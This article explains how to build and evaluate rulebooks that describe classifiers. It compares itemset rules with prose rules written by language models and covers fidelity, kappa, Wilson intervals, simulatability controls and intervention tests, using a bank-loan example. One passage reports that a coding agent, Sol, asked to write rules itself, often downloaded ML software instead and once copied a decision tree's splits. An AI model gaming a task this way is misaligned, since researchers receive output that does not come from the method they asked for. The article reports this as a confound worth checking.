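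CLIPPER's success on tables came partly from the meanings of column names. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all names with codes such as "a01", its average error on eight datasets rose from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent. Writing one rule at a time also helped. With 1,200 rows, it gave an error of 22.4 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent for asking for the whole classifier at once.

CLIPPER's rulebooks are short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the version and the amount of data. However, each rule has a weight, and the program starts with a default score and adds the weights of all the rules that apply. If the loan rules worked this way, rule B might apply to someone and still be too weak to overturn the default of approval. A person would need to know the weights and add them up to use the rules.

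Zhou and colleagues write their prose rulebooks with structured prompt optimization, which starts with no rules. If a rule applies to a document and gives the wrong label, a language model adds an exception to the rule. If no rule applies and the default label is wrong, the language model drafts a new rule. The method keeps every draft and chooses at most eight of them. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

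| Task | Language model without rules | With the rulebook | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal contracts | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.851 |
| Acceptance of research papers | 0.789 | 0.795 | 0.825 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.517 | 0.597 | 0.652 |

The rulebook clearly helped on contracts and readmissions, but the gain on research papers was small enough to be due to chance. The effect also depended on which model read the rulebook. With the small model Qwen3-4B in place of GPT-4.1 mini, the rulebook raised the score on readmissions but lowered it on the other two tasks.

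The readmission rulebook has only four rules, but they are long. Without its four worked examples, the rule about cancer and transplant patients is about 180 words long, and most of those words describe five exceptions. The added text does not always make a rule clearer. One of the two rules for research papers predicts rejection, but its title, "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", describes its exceptions. Someone who skimmed the titles would think the rule predicts acceptance.

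The scores for Narrative Learning, CLIPPER and the prose rulebooks all measure accuracy, not fidelity to another model. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) has a language model write search patterns for text and can learn from an existing model's recorded answers instead of true labels.

### The cost of checking and the stability of the rules

A program can apply rules A and B to 1,000 applicants almost instantly, but prose rules need a person or language model to read every input. Zhou and colleagues ask a language model about each rule separately, so checking four rules on 1,000 hospital summaries takes 4,000 calls. Butler and colleagues ask all ten questions in a single call, which requires fewer calls but might let one answer influence another.

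Patterns can run much faster than a prompted language model. RuleChef's patterns took 0.6 milliseconds to find personal information in a passage from a court decision, while prompting a language model took about 1,500 milliseconds.

Making a separate call for each rule and document helps when choosing among rules. With 50 candidate rules and 400 test documents, this takes 20,000 calls. The program can then score any of the roughly 655 million possible sets of up to eight rules using only the saved answers. Editing a rule takes more work in prose, however. If the bank changes £20,000 to £21,000 in rule A, it only has to rerun a calculation. If a hospital changes "unstable" to "seriously unstable", the reader has to check the documents against that rule again.

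Rules written by language models can also change from one attempt to the next. Baker found that individual rulebooks varied a lot, took a majority vote among three, and left open whether repeated runs would produce similar rules. The same configuration of RuleChef scored 80.9 in one experiment and 78.7 in another on items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers. RuleChef's rules are exact, so exact conditions do not guarantee stability when a language model chooses the conditions. Conventional itemset miners can give the same rules every time for the same data and settings, but a different sample may change the rules, and using a different local explainer changed CFIRE's.

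Two rulebooks, like two readers, can have similar scores but label some inputs differently. If each matches the loan model on 93 per cent of applicants, they could disagree on as many as 14 per cent. Comparing the labels that the rulebooks give to the same inputs reveals these disagreements. It also avoids counting a change from "little income" to "low earnings" as a difference when the reader treats the two phrases alike.

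### Translating one form into the other

Mining exact rules and then having a language model explain them might combine the benefits of both forms. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) tested this approach on rules mined from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, such as which company makes a rocket engine. These rules can link several objects, so they are more complicated than itemset rules over a table, but the translation problem is similar. Three people rated the correctness of explanations for 100 rules on a scale from 1 to 5.

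GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3.94 with a simple prompt, 4.21 when the prompt also stated what kind of thing each variable referred to, and 4.28 when it also had to reason in steps. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, at 4.67, with 4.80 for rules with two parts and 4.61 for rules with three. With the simple prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations included an average of 0.22 objects that were not in the rule and left out 0.06 that were.

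Some errors changed which cases a rule covered. When Gemini had to infer the kind of object from three examples, all of them tennis players, it described a rule about professional athletes as a rule about tennis players, which would exclude every other athlete.

An explanation can also include every part of a rule but omit how reliable the rule is. Gemini turned one rule into "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range." The researchers had kept rules with a confidence as low as 10 per cent, and this sentence doesn't indicate how often the rule holds. Their definition of correctness covers a rule's parts and logic, but not whether readers would apply the explanation to the same cases as the original rule.

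Automatic checking is only a partial solution. A language model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, so the model was fairly good at distinguishing better explanations from worse ones but could miss errors in individual cases.

The reader may also fail to follow a translated rule. In *TABLET*, Slack and Singh (2023) fitted simple rule sets to tabular data, had GPT-3 rewrite them as prose, and gave the prose to other language models. One of these models, Flan-T5, had an average F1 score 91 per cent higher than the rule sets' own. This is good for classification, but it means Flan-T5 was not simply applying the rules. In another test, Slack and Singh used instructions that described a typical member of each class, then swapped the class labels. A model that followed the instructions would have changed every answer, but two language models kept about half of theirs.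 Newer models may follow instructions better, but the test is still worth repeating with them.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect*, used decision trees to sort training examples into groups and had GPT-4 Turbo summarize each group as prose rules. With the rules and some examples in its prompt, a small language model averaged an F1 score of 64.8 per cent on nine datasets, compared with 52.5 for the trees. The prompted model therefore classified better than the trees, but because its predictions differed from theirs, the prompt would be a poor description of the trees.

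Translating prose into itemsets creates the opposite problem, because the translator has to add information. The bank's text gives no cut point for "little income", so the translator has to get one from somewhere else, such as the model's decisions. Replacing a word like "unstable" with a list of keywords would make the rule exact but change which hospital summaries it covers.

### What a fair comparison would need

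A fair test of the two forms would control several things:

- **The target.** Both methods should describe the same model's recorded outputs, and the researcher should score them on the same inputs, which neither method has seen.
- **The information.** Both should get the same examples, the same number of queries to the model and the same columns. If the prose can refer to the number of ticked boxes, the itemset miner should get a column for it.
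- **The length.** A limit on the number of rules would favour prose, since one prose rule can run to 180 words. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the settings for their competing methods do not amount to a common limit on complexity. A limit on total words, with each itemset written out plainly, would be better. The researcher could compare fidelity at 50, 100 and 200 words.
- **The reader.** The same people or the same language model should apply both rulebooks. If people apply the prose and a program applies the itemsets, the result also depends on human mistakes. A separate score for the program would show how much the readers lose.
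- **The number of attempts.** Each method should produce several rulebooks, and the researcher should report all their scores rather than the best one.

Language models need extra checks. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) found that, on tables about decisions, small open models lost roughly 5 to 40 per cent of their performance to formatting mistakes, such as inventing labels, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost nothing. Researchers should therefore report invalid answers separately. Disguising the column names would show whether a rulebook's author is describing this loan model or lenders in general, and reversing the labels in the rulebook would show whether its reader is following it.

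The researcher should also check how the rules were found. Kumar and colleagues asked a coding agent, Sol, to write readable rules by studying examples. In 10 of 24 runs, it downloaded standard machine-learning software instead, and in one it fitted a decision tree and copied out the splits. When they explicitly prohibited this, Sol's average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7 to 22.9 per cent. A language model that writes prose could do the same, and the study would then compare two versions of a rule miner's output.

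No published study seems to have compared prose and itemset rules as global explanations of the same tabular model under conditions like these. Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE on the same judges, but those judges classify text. The closest study on tables is *MaNtLE* (Menon, Zaman and Srivastava, 2023), which trained a language model on about 200,000 synthetic tasks to explain a classifier's decisions in sentences. It compared this model with Anchors, which produces exact rules, using four kinds of classifier on three datasets about income, reoffending and travel insurance.

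Each method explained sets of ten inputs and could query the classifier at most 15 times. On average, MaNtLE's sentences were 11 per cent more faithful than the rules from Anchors. In a user study on the income data, people correctly predicted the classifier's decisions in at least 25 per cent more cases with MaNtLE's explanations than with those from Anchors or LIME.

This is evidence that prose can work well when queries are scarce, but it does not settle how prose and itemset rules compare in general. Anchors normally uses many more queries, so the limit put it at a disadvantage. In the automated test, a program translated MaNtLE's sentences into exact conditions before applying them, which removed most of the uncertainty about how a person would read them. MaNtLE also tended to oversimplify. In one test, the planted rule required two conditions, but MaNtLE's explanation mentioned only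 one and said the label was "definitely" right. An explanation that fits ten applicants also may not describe how the model treats the other 990.

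## Measuring whether a rulebook agrees with the model

In practice, a rulebook's fidelity has to come from a sample of inputs, x₁, …, xₙ. With g(R, r, x) again standing for the label that reader r gives to input x under rulebook R:

fidelity = (number of inputs for which g(R, r, xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

An input that gets no label from the rulebook should count as a mismatch. Otherwise a rulebook could score 100 per cent by covering a single easy case. For rules A and B, fidelity is 930 / 1,000, or 93 per cent.

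### Easy matches

Approving everyone would match the model on 800 applicants, so the rules add only 130 matches. They also match the model less often on refusals (165 of 200, or 82.5 per cent) than on approvals (765 of 800, or 95.6 per cent). The refusal figure matters more to anyone who mainly wants to know whom the model refuses.

Cohen's kappa corrects fidelity for matches that would occur by chance:

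κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the fidelity, and c is the agreement expected if the rules and the model refused applicants independently, each at its actual rate. Both refuse 20 per cent of applicants, so c = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and κ = 0.25 / 0.32 = 0.78. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a rulebook that approves everyone. For the second employee, who counts incomes under £25,000 as low, fidelity is 88.2 per cent and kappa is 0.67.

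Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the labels are the same, as in two of the collections that Gajcin and colleagues used. If a judge calls 97 of 100 texts harmful, the single rule "everything is harmful" has a fidelity of 97 per cent and an F1 score of 0.98, but a kappa of 0.

Two classifiers often match simply because both are right, and kappa does not correct for this. Gao and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on 281 test inputs that their language-model classifiers had labelled wrongly. The rules from J-Miner matched the classifiers on 88.8 per cent of all test inputs but only 66.2 per cent of the mislabelled ones. Rules that tested for literal words matched on 50.9 per cent of the mislabelled inputs.

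Gao and colleagues then kept the same variables but fitted the rules to the true labels instead of the classifiers' labels. Average fidelity barely changed, from 88.8 to 88.7 per cent. On the inputs the classifiers got wrong, it fell from 66.2 to 63.7 per cent, a difference of about seven inputs. Average fidelity therefore did not show whether rules were fitted to copy a classifier or to be correct, and even fidelity on the classifiers' mistakes was only weak evidence.

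*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model may give different outputs for the same input on different runs. If a model refuses an applicant in seven runs out of ten, even a perfect rulebook will predict that decision correctly only 70 per cent of the time. Running each test input several times would show how much of the mismatch comes from this variation.

### Sampling error and small groups

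The bank also wants to know how well the rules will describe decisions about future applicants. If the 1,000 are a random sample of the people who apply, a Wilson interval gives a plausible range for fidelity among all of them. The limits of the 95 per cent interval are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval runs from 91.2 to 94.4 per cent for 930 matches out of 1,000, and from 86.3 to 96.6 per cent for 93 out of 100. With about 90 answers per group, as in the GloVE user study, the interval would be about 20 percentage points wide.

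Even when the interval is narrow, the rules can disagree with the model on a whole group of applicants. Suppose the staff improve the rules until they match the model on 980 of the 1,000 applicants, and the other 20 are the only ones with incomes over £150,000. The rules approve all 20 and the model refuses them. Fidelity is 98 per cent overall but zero for this group. A random sample of 100 applicants would contain about two of them, and whoever checked the results might dismiss both as oddities.

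The bank should therefore calculate fidelity separately for the groups it cares about. The original rules already divide the applicants into four groups:

| Conditions met | Applicants | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 30 | 100% |
| Neither | 800 | 95.6% |
| A only | 120 | 87.5% |
| B only | 50 | 60% |

The interval for the last group runs from 46 to 72 per cent, so the rules may do no better there than a coin toss. The bank can narrow the interval by testing more applications of that kind, including made-up ones. If it checks dozens of groups, a few will probably look bad by chance, so it should retest those on new applications before changing the rules.

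Even a test with no mismatches leaves some doubt. If the rules are wrong about a share q of applicants, the chance of seeing no mismatch among 300 random applicants is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This is about 5 per cent when q is 1 per cent, so finding no mismatches is good evidence that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. For a sample of n applicants, the corresponding limit is approximately 3/n. At a bank with 100,000 applicants a year, a 1 per cent rate would mean 1,000 wrong descriptions. If the rules were wrong about everyone in a group that made up 0.5 per cent of applicants, a sample of 300 would miss the whole group about 22 per cent of the time.

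### Scoring single rules

Fidelity is a score for the whole rulebook, but a refused applicant may care only about the rule that applies to them. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures that help here, assuming that a system gives every input x one explanation.

- Consistency at x is the probability that a random input with the same explanation as x also gets the same label from the model.
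- Sufficiency at x is the probability that a random input to which x's explanation applies gets the same label as x, even if the system gave that input a different explanation.

Suppose the bank explains each decision with the first rule that applies, and rule A comes before rule B. For a refused applicant, sufficiency is the confidence of the rule given as the explanation, and consistency is that rule's confidence among only the people whom no earlier rule covers. Rule B has a sufficiency of 75 per cent but a consistency of 60 per cent, because it is the explanation for only the 50 people it covers whom rule A does not. For rule A, both figures are 90 per cent.

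Average consistency scores the whole system. It is the probability that the model treats a randomly chosen applicant the same way as another randomly chosen applicant with the same explanation. For applicants with rule A, this probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. It is 52 per cent for rule B and 91.6 per cent for the default. Weighting these by the 150, 50 and 800 applicants gives 88.2 per cent, which happens to equal the second employee's fidelity.

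In the loan example, consistency is 88.2 per cent. This is lower than the rules' fidelity of 93 per cent because consistency compares applicants with each other rather than with the more common label in their group. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the shortfall in consistency is always between one and two times the error rate of the best fixed label for each explanation. Here the shortfall is 11.8 per cent and the error rate is 7 per cent.

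Consistency should not replace fidelity. If someone swapped "refuse" and "approve" throughout the rules, fidelity would fall to 7 per cent, but consistency would stay at 88.2 per cent because the groups would be the same.

Both measures also need explanations that recur. Dasgupta and colleagues tried four ways of highlighting words in film reviews to explain a sentiment classifier. Highlighting the most heavily weighted word had an estimated consistency of 0.69, compared with 0.37 for always highlighting the first word. Highlighting the whole review had a true consistency of 1 but an estimated consistency of 0, because no two reviews were identical and the estimator had nothing to compare. In another test, the classifier was a decision tree with 2,048 branches, which also provided the explanations. The true score was again 1, but the estimate took 4,300 test inputs to reach 0.9.

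A rulebook with three possible explanations is much easier to test than one written in prose. Someone has to decide which inputs each prose rule applies to, so the sufficiency of a prose rulebook depends on the reader.

### Where the test inputs come from

Suppose a marketing campaign brings the bank many new customers who have no guarantor. The share of applicants who meet only condition B rises from 5 to 25 per cent, and the share who meet neither condition falls from 80 to 60 per cent. If the model treats each group as before, fidelity becomes:

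0.12 × 87.5 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.03 × 100 + 0.60 × 95.6 = 85.9 per cent

The rules and the model are unchanged, but they now agree less often because more applicants belong to the group on which they agree least.

A change in the population can also change which explanation method looks best. Dasgupta and colleagues divided the Adult income data into two populations with different proportions of high earners. Of four methods, Anchors had the highest consistency in one population (0.934) and SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). They advise testing an explanation method on the people it will serve before using it in practice.

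The right test inputs depend on the claim. To describe decisions about next month's applicants, the bank should test the rules on recent ones. To claim that the rules hold for every possible applicant, it should also test unusual combinations, such as a high income with enormous debts. A sample with equal numbers of refusals and approvals is useful for studying refusals, but it changes the score. The rules would match the model on about 89.1 per cent of such a sample, while a rule that approves everyone would match it on 50 per cent.

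Made-up inputs can be too unrealistic to be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticizes earlier tests for inserting random words or producing medically inconsistent patient records. Its own tests used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features, so a reader had to predict how a model would respond to a realistic change.

The test inputs should be new to the rulebook's author, whatever their source. If the staff member chose the limits of £20,000 and 40 per cent by studying these 1,000 applicants, 93 per cent is probably too optimistic. Adding a separate exception for each of the 70 mismatched applicants would raise fidelity to 100 per cent on the old applicants, but the exceptions would be almost useless for new ones. More rules do not guarantee a better match. On Cora, a standard test network, the 77 rules in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules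 for Node Classification in SGCs* had a fidelity of 90.7 per cent, while a competing method's 318 rules reached 78.6 per cent.

Choosing among finished rulebooks causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose someone tests 20 rulebooks, each with a true fidelity of 90 per cent, on 200 inputs. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 94 per cent by luck. The author can use one set of inputs to write the rules and another to choose among the rulebooks, but should keep a third for the final score. Anyone who edits the rules after looking at the mismatches in that third set needs a new set for the final score.

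### Readers who already know the task

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict a model's labels on new inputs using an explanation. For a rulebook, it is measured the same way as fidelity, but the purpose is to find out how much the explanation helps the reader. A reader who already knows a lot about loans may predict a bank's decisions well without the rulebook, so a high score may reflect the reader's knowledge instead.

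*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examines this problem in language-model readers. The researchers used six datasets, with tasks such as identifying someone's profession from a biography or the sentiment of a film review. They took an existing classifier for each dataset and asked four language models to predict its labels. The readers received different prompts:

- only the task description and the names of the classes
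- the same information with 20 example texts and the classifier's labels
- various kinds of explanation, with or without the examples

Some of the explanations were global and listed the concepts most important to each class, so they loosely resemble a rulebook. Others gave the important words in each example or a short written reason for its label.

The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was right about half of them and wrong about the other half. A reader who always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. But readers given only the task description and class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Matching the classifier on every text it labelled correctly would account for only 0.5, so these readers must also have matched at least 40 per cent of its mistakes, presumably because the same texts misled both models.

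Adding concept explanations generally raised the score by only one to three points for three of the four readers. Each reader's predictions under any two prompts agreed 77 to 90 per cent of the time on average, even when one prompt had only the class names. Explanations lowered the score for the fourth reader, Llama 3.1 8B.

The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the average score. In one test, readers had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another gave academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the label "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

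On IMDB film reviews, readers mostly ignored the classifier. Given only the class names, every reader identified the true sentiment more than 90 per cent of the time but matched the classifier on only about half of the texts. Scores generally fell when the researchers told readers to reproduce the classifier's output even if they disagreed with it.

Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, perhaps because the reader models could not easily solve that task without help. The researchers note that these results do not prove the readers did not use the explanations. The readers were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and generated no reasoning before answering. Stronger models may follow explanations better, but they also have more prior knowledge of most tasks.

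Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1" keeps the reader from relying on prior knowledge about surgeons, but the explanation may still reveal which class is which. To test this, the researchers made an explanation that only named the classes, for example by associating Class 0 with the concept "surgeon". Its average score was 0.138 higher than with no explanation and 0.022 higher than with the best real explanation method. When the class names were visible, the same explanation changed the score by only 0.002, so hiding the names had turned the test into one of working out which label meant which class.

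### Controls for the reader

The simplest control is to test the same reader without the rulebook. Suppose the bank uses a language model as its reader and gets these results:

| What the reader receives | Applicants matched |
|---|---|
| The task description | 850 |
| The task description and 20 past decisions | 880 |
| The task description and the rulebook | 930 |

The rulebook added only 80 of the 930 matches. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides such a gain by the largest gain possible, which here is 150, so the rulebook provides 53 per cent of the possible improvement. The 20 past decisions provide 20 per cent. If these examples had done as well as the rulebook, the bank could have shown people the examples instead. A reader who gets both the examples and the rulebook should be compared with one who gets only the examples.

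The bank should also give the reader an altered rulebook and check whether its labels change accordingly, as Slack and Singh did by swapping the class labels. Smaller alterations can work too, but they may barely change the overall score. Deleting rule B should change the labels of the 50 people who meet only its condition. Because the model approves 20 of them, fidelity falls only from 93 to 92 per cent. A reader who never used rule B and one who always followed it would therefore have similar scores, so the bank should look at those 50 labels directly.

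If the bank hides the words "approve" and "refuse", it also needs a baseline that reveals them, such as a note that outcome 1 means refusal. A rulebook that does no better than this note gives the reader no useful information about the model.

Test inputs on which the model behaves unexpectedly are especially useful. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends including extra cases that the model gets wrong. A bank that does not yet know who will repay could instead use applicants for whom a reader without the rulebook mispredicts the model's decision. It should choose them using a different reader from the one it is testing, since an inconsistent reader would probably do better on its own worst cases the second time even without the rulebook. It should also report the score on these applicants separately, because they are not typical.

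Finally, one reader is not enough, because results can differ between readers. A study that used only Llama 3.1 8B would have concluded that explanations make prediction worse, while results from the other three readers suggested the opposite. A high score can also come from a reader that departs from the rules. Gao and colleagues trained two small text models to supply the inputs to J-Miner's rules. The model that also learned from the classifiers' final labels had a fidelity of 93.3 per cent, compared with 91.1 for the other, but it matched the rules' original decisions no more often (87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.2). Some of its extra fidelity therefore came from information about the answer that the rules did not contain.

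### Whether explanations improve predictions

Several 2026 studies with suitable baselines found that a language model's explanations of its own decisions help others predict its behaviour. The explanations covered single decisions, so the results apply only indirectly to rulebooks. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, five language models predicted the decisions of 18 others on 7,000 pairs of related cases. With explanations, the predictors achieved between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent of the possible improvement, depending on the model that wrote the explanations. The average was 42.8 per cent for diabetes cases and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas.

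The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. The replacements were nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 models, the improvement was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. Across the five model families, models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

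The averages also hide explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which made up roughly 5 to 15 per cent of the total, depending on the model. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because the models answered inconsistently. For Qwen3-32B, the measured improvement was 35.6 per cent, while a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 77.8 per cent.

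Explanations seem to help people less than they help language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first after seeing its answer to a related question and then after also seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Because the explanation always came second, the small gain in accuracy might come from seeing the question again. In the study by Martí-Pérez and colleagues, vague rules for heartbeat recordings also raised confidence much more than accuracy.

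Language-model readers gained far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions people also answered, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time. A rulebook that helps a language model may therefore not help people much.

The choice of test questions also affected the results, so a researcher could make an explanation look better or worse by choosing which questions to ask. People gained six points on questions with added background facts and lost two on questions written by GPT-3.5. For the weaker language model, replacing a key word with a related one often produced the largest gains, while changing words such as "some" and "all" was among the most useful tests for the stronger one.

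Fluent wording alone does not seem to help. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Some explanations used a fixed template that quoted the sentence with the most influence on the original answer. For others, a language model rewrote the evidence as a concise, fluent explanation. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers predicted exactly.

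| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the quoted sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Fluent rewriting | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The rewriting may have removed exact words that the predictor needed, so fluency itself may not be the cause. Either way, an author who polishes a rulebook's prose should test the new version, because a smoother sentence can leave out the detail that decides a case.

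The large gains from step-by-step reasoning also need a control. When GPT-5 mini read Llama's reasoning and predicted the other two models' answers, it gained 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of the gain for Llama's own answers. Most of the benefit probably came from help with the passage rather than information about Llama. The bank could run a similar check by giving readers a rulebook written for another lender's model. If that rulebook helped almost as much as the original, the original would mainly describe how lenders behave in general.

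Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the three language models, with or without their explanations. Step-by-step reasoning did well in this test too. But for the template explanations, the models and scores that showed larger gains in one test often did not in the other. With only three models, these correlations are very uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that an explanation that immediately helps a reader will also help train a model to imitate the original.

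### When measures disagree

Which rulebook scores higher can depend on the measure. On the OpenAIMod texts, GELPE's rules had higher fidelity to LlamaGuard than GloVE's but a much lower F1 score, so someone who wanted to know which texts LlamaGuard flags would have good reason to prefer GloVE's.

The disagreement can be sharper for explanations of single decisions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* compares eight ways of scoring these explanations, which differ in what they take the explanation to claim, which altered inputs they examine and how they combine the results. One criterion, which shares the name sufficiency with Dasgupta's but is different, keeps only the features named in the explanation and checks whether the model still supports its decision. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features and checks whether the support disappears.

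Suppose an applicant meets both A and B, and the model treats this person exactly as the rules do. The explanation is "little income and heavy debts". If the bank keeps those two entries and replaces the others with an approved applicant's, the model still refuses, so the explanation scores perfectly on sufficiency. If the bank replaces only the income and debt entries, the model again refuses, because the applicant is still a new customer without a guarantor, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, since rule A is sufficient for the refusal but not necessary.

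The choice has practical consequences in the United States, where lenders must tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. The same paper gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise a risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, a common method, split the 4 points equally, giving the first two factors 2 points each. A lender that gives the two reasons with the highest values will therefore name late payments and enquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would lower the score more, by 4 points. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

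Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and an applicant has both, changing one makes no difference, so neither would count as a reason. The paper argues that the measure should depend on the purpose of the explanation, and that whoever chooses it should defend the choice. For the loan rulebook, fidelity is a sensible measure if the bank wants to predict decisions about similar applicants. A refused applicant who wants to know whether finding a guarantor would help needs evidence about what the model does when that entry changes.

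## Testing whether the rules name what the model responds to

The model refuses 30 of the 50 applicants who meet only rule B's condition. All 30 are new customers without a guarantor. If they had a guarantor, neither rule would cover them and the default would be approval, so the bank's text implies that all 30 would get a loan. To check this, the staff re-enter the 30 applications, changing only the guarantor entry from "no" to "yes". The model approves 9 and refuses the other 21.

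The rulebook therefore matches the model on 30 per cent of the edited applications, compared with 93 per cent of the original ones. The sample of 30 edited applications is small, but the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 17 to 48 per cent, so a guarantor probably helps fewer than half of such applicants.

Nobody could have worked this out from the earlier coverage, confidence and fidelity scores, which all depend on the model's decisions about the original 1,000 applications. Those scores would be the same whether the model approved all 30 edited applications or none.

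Correlated features can produce such a gap, as in the dispute over COMPAS. For example, new customers without a guarantor may also have larger debts, and the model may respond mainly to the debts. Comparing new customers with and without guarantors would not show which feature matters to the model, because the two groups would also differ in their debts. The two versions of each application avoid this problem because they differ only in the guarantor entry.

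The model might still use the guarantor entry for the 21 people whose refusals did not change. It might require new customers to have both a guarantor and light debts, so that adding a guarantor alone would not help someone who lacks both. The staff can test this by lowering the debts entered for these people, with and without a guarantor. Either way the rulebook is wrong, because it implies that a guarantor alone is enough. A more accurate version would be "It refuses most new customers without a guarantor, but finding one usually does not change its decision."

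### Running an intervention test

The same procedure, an intervention test, works for any condition in a rulebook:

1. Choose one condition, and find inputs on which it should decide the label. For the guarantor, these are the 30 refused applicants whom only rule B covers.
2. Change that condition and nothing else.
3. Check that the edited input is realistic.
4. Write down the label that the rulebook gives the edited input before looking at the model's answer. If the rules are in prose, a reader has to do this.
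5. Count how often the model's label changes as predicted.

The staff should also test predictions that nothing will change. If the 30 applicants who meet both conditions found a guarantor, rule A would still cover them, so the rulebook predicts 30 refusals. It also predicts that the 30 applicants covered only by rule B would still be refused if their incomes were higher. If a higher income got 15 of them approved, the rulebook would be missing something more important than the guarantor. Another useful test is to remove the guarantor from approved new customers, which should lead to refusals.

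Changing one input alone can be hard when another depends on it. Suppose an applicant earns £18,000 and owes £8,100, or 45 per cent of their income, and the staff raise the income to £21,000. If they leave the debt column at 45 per cent, the application now describes someone who owes £9,450. If they keep the debt at £8,100, the column falls to 38.6 per cent, and both parts of rule A's condition have changed.

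Both edits are reasonable. Keeping the debt column at 45 per cent tests whether the model responds to the income column, while keeping the debt at £8,100 shows what would happen if the applicant got a pay rise. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (Parafita and Vitrià, 2019) argues for the second kind of edit when explaining image classifiers. It wants explanations to follow a causal model of the data, so that changing one property also changes whatever depends on it. The second kind makes sense for advice to applicants, but an edit that changes two columns cannot show which one the model responded to.

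Unrealistic edits can also mislead, since the model's answer about an applicant who earns £400,000 and owes ten times that would reveal little about ordinary applicants. Text is even harder to edit. If someone changes "unstable" to "stable" in a hospital summary but leaves in a plan for urgent treatment, the summary contradicts itself, and if they also rewrite the plan, they have changed more than one thing. They also need to ask the reader whether the rule's condition still applies, since a reader who still considers the patient unstable would predict no change.

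For a numerical condition, the staff can change the value in small steps. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) describes a method that gradually edits a property of an image and measures how strongly the classifier's predictions respond. The staff could similarly raise an applicant's income by £500 at a time and note where the decision changes. If it usually changed at about £21,500, they would know that rule A has the right column but the wrong cut point.

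### Editing images to test written rules

Zablocki et al. built an intervention test into GIFT, their method for explaining image classifiers in words. GIFT alters images until the classifier's label changes. A second model describes each alteration, such as "The red thing became purple". A language model then reads many of these descriptions, along with the labels before and after, and proposes rules for the whole classifier. The language model never queries the classifier, so its proposals may be wrong.

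GIFT tests a proposed rule by using an image-editing model to add the rule's concept to images that lack it and remove it from images that have it. This is a much stronger check than CLoVE's verifier, which only compares concepts with a list of influential words. Editing images takes a lot of compute, so GIFT first discards concepts that have little statistical association with the label.

Zablocki et al. calculate two scores from the edits:

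PNS = changes in the predicted direction / all images

CaCE = (changes in the predicted direction − changes in the opposite direction) / all images

PNS estimates the probability that the concept is both a necessary and a sufficient cause of the label. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the net change in labels. If 40 of 200 labels change as the rule predicts and 10 change the other way, PNS is 20 per cent and CaCE is 15 per cent.

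The first experiment used computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Zablocki et al. trained 12 classifiers, each to detect one thing, such as a cyan object or a yellow rubber object. GIFT produced two to six candidate rules for each classifier, and ranking them using the edits put the true rule first for 11 of the 12. When the second model described the original and altered images separately instead of the difference between them, the method succeeded for only 4.

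In the one failure, the classifier detected red metal objects, but the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object", which had CaCE scores of about 43 and 12 per cent. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the resulting rule scored about 62 per cent. The scores could therefore be used to identify the right rule, but only after someone had proposed it.

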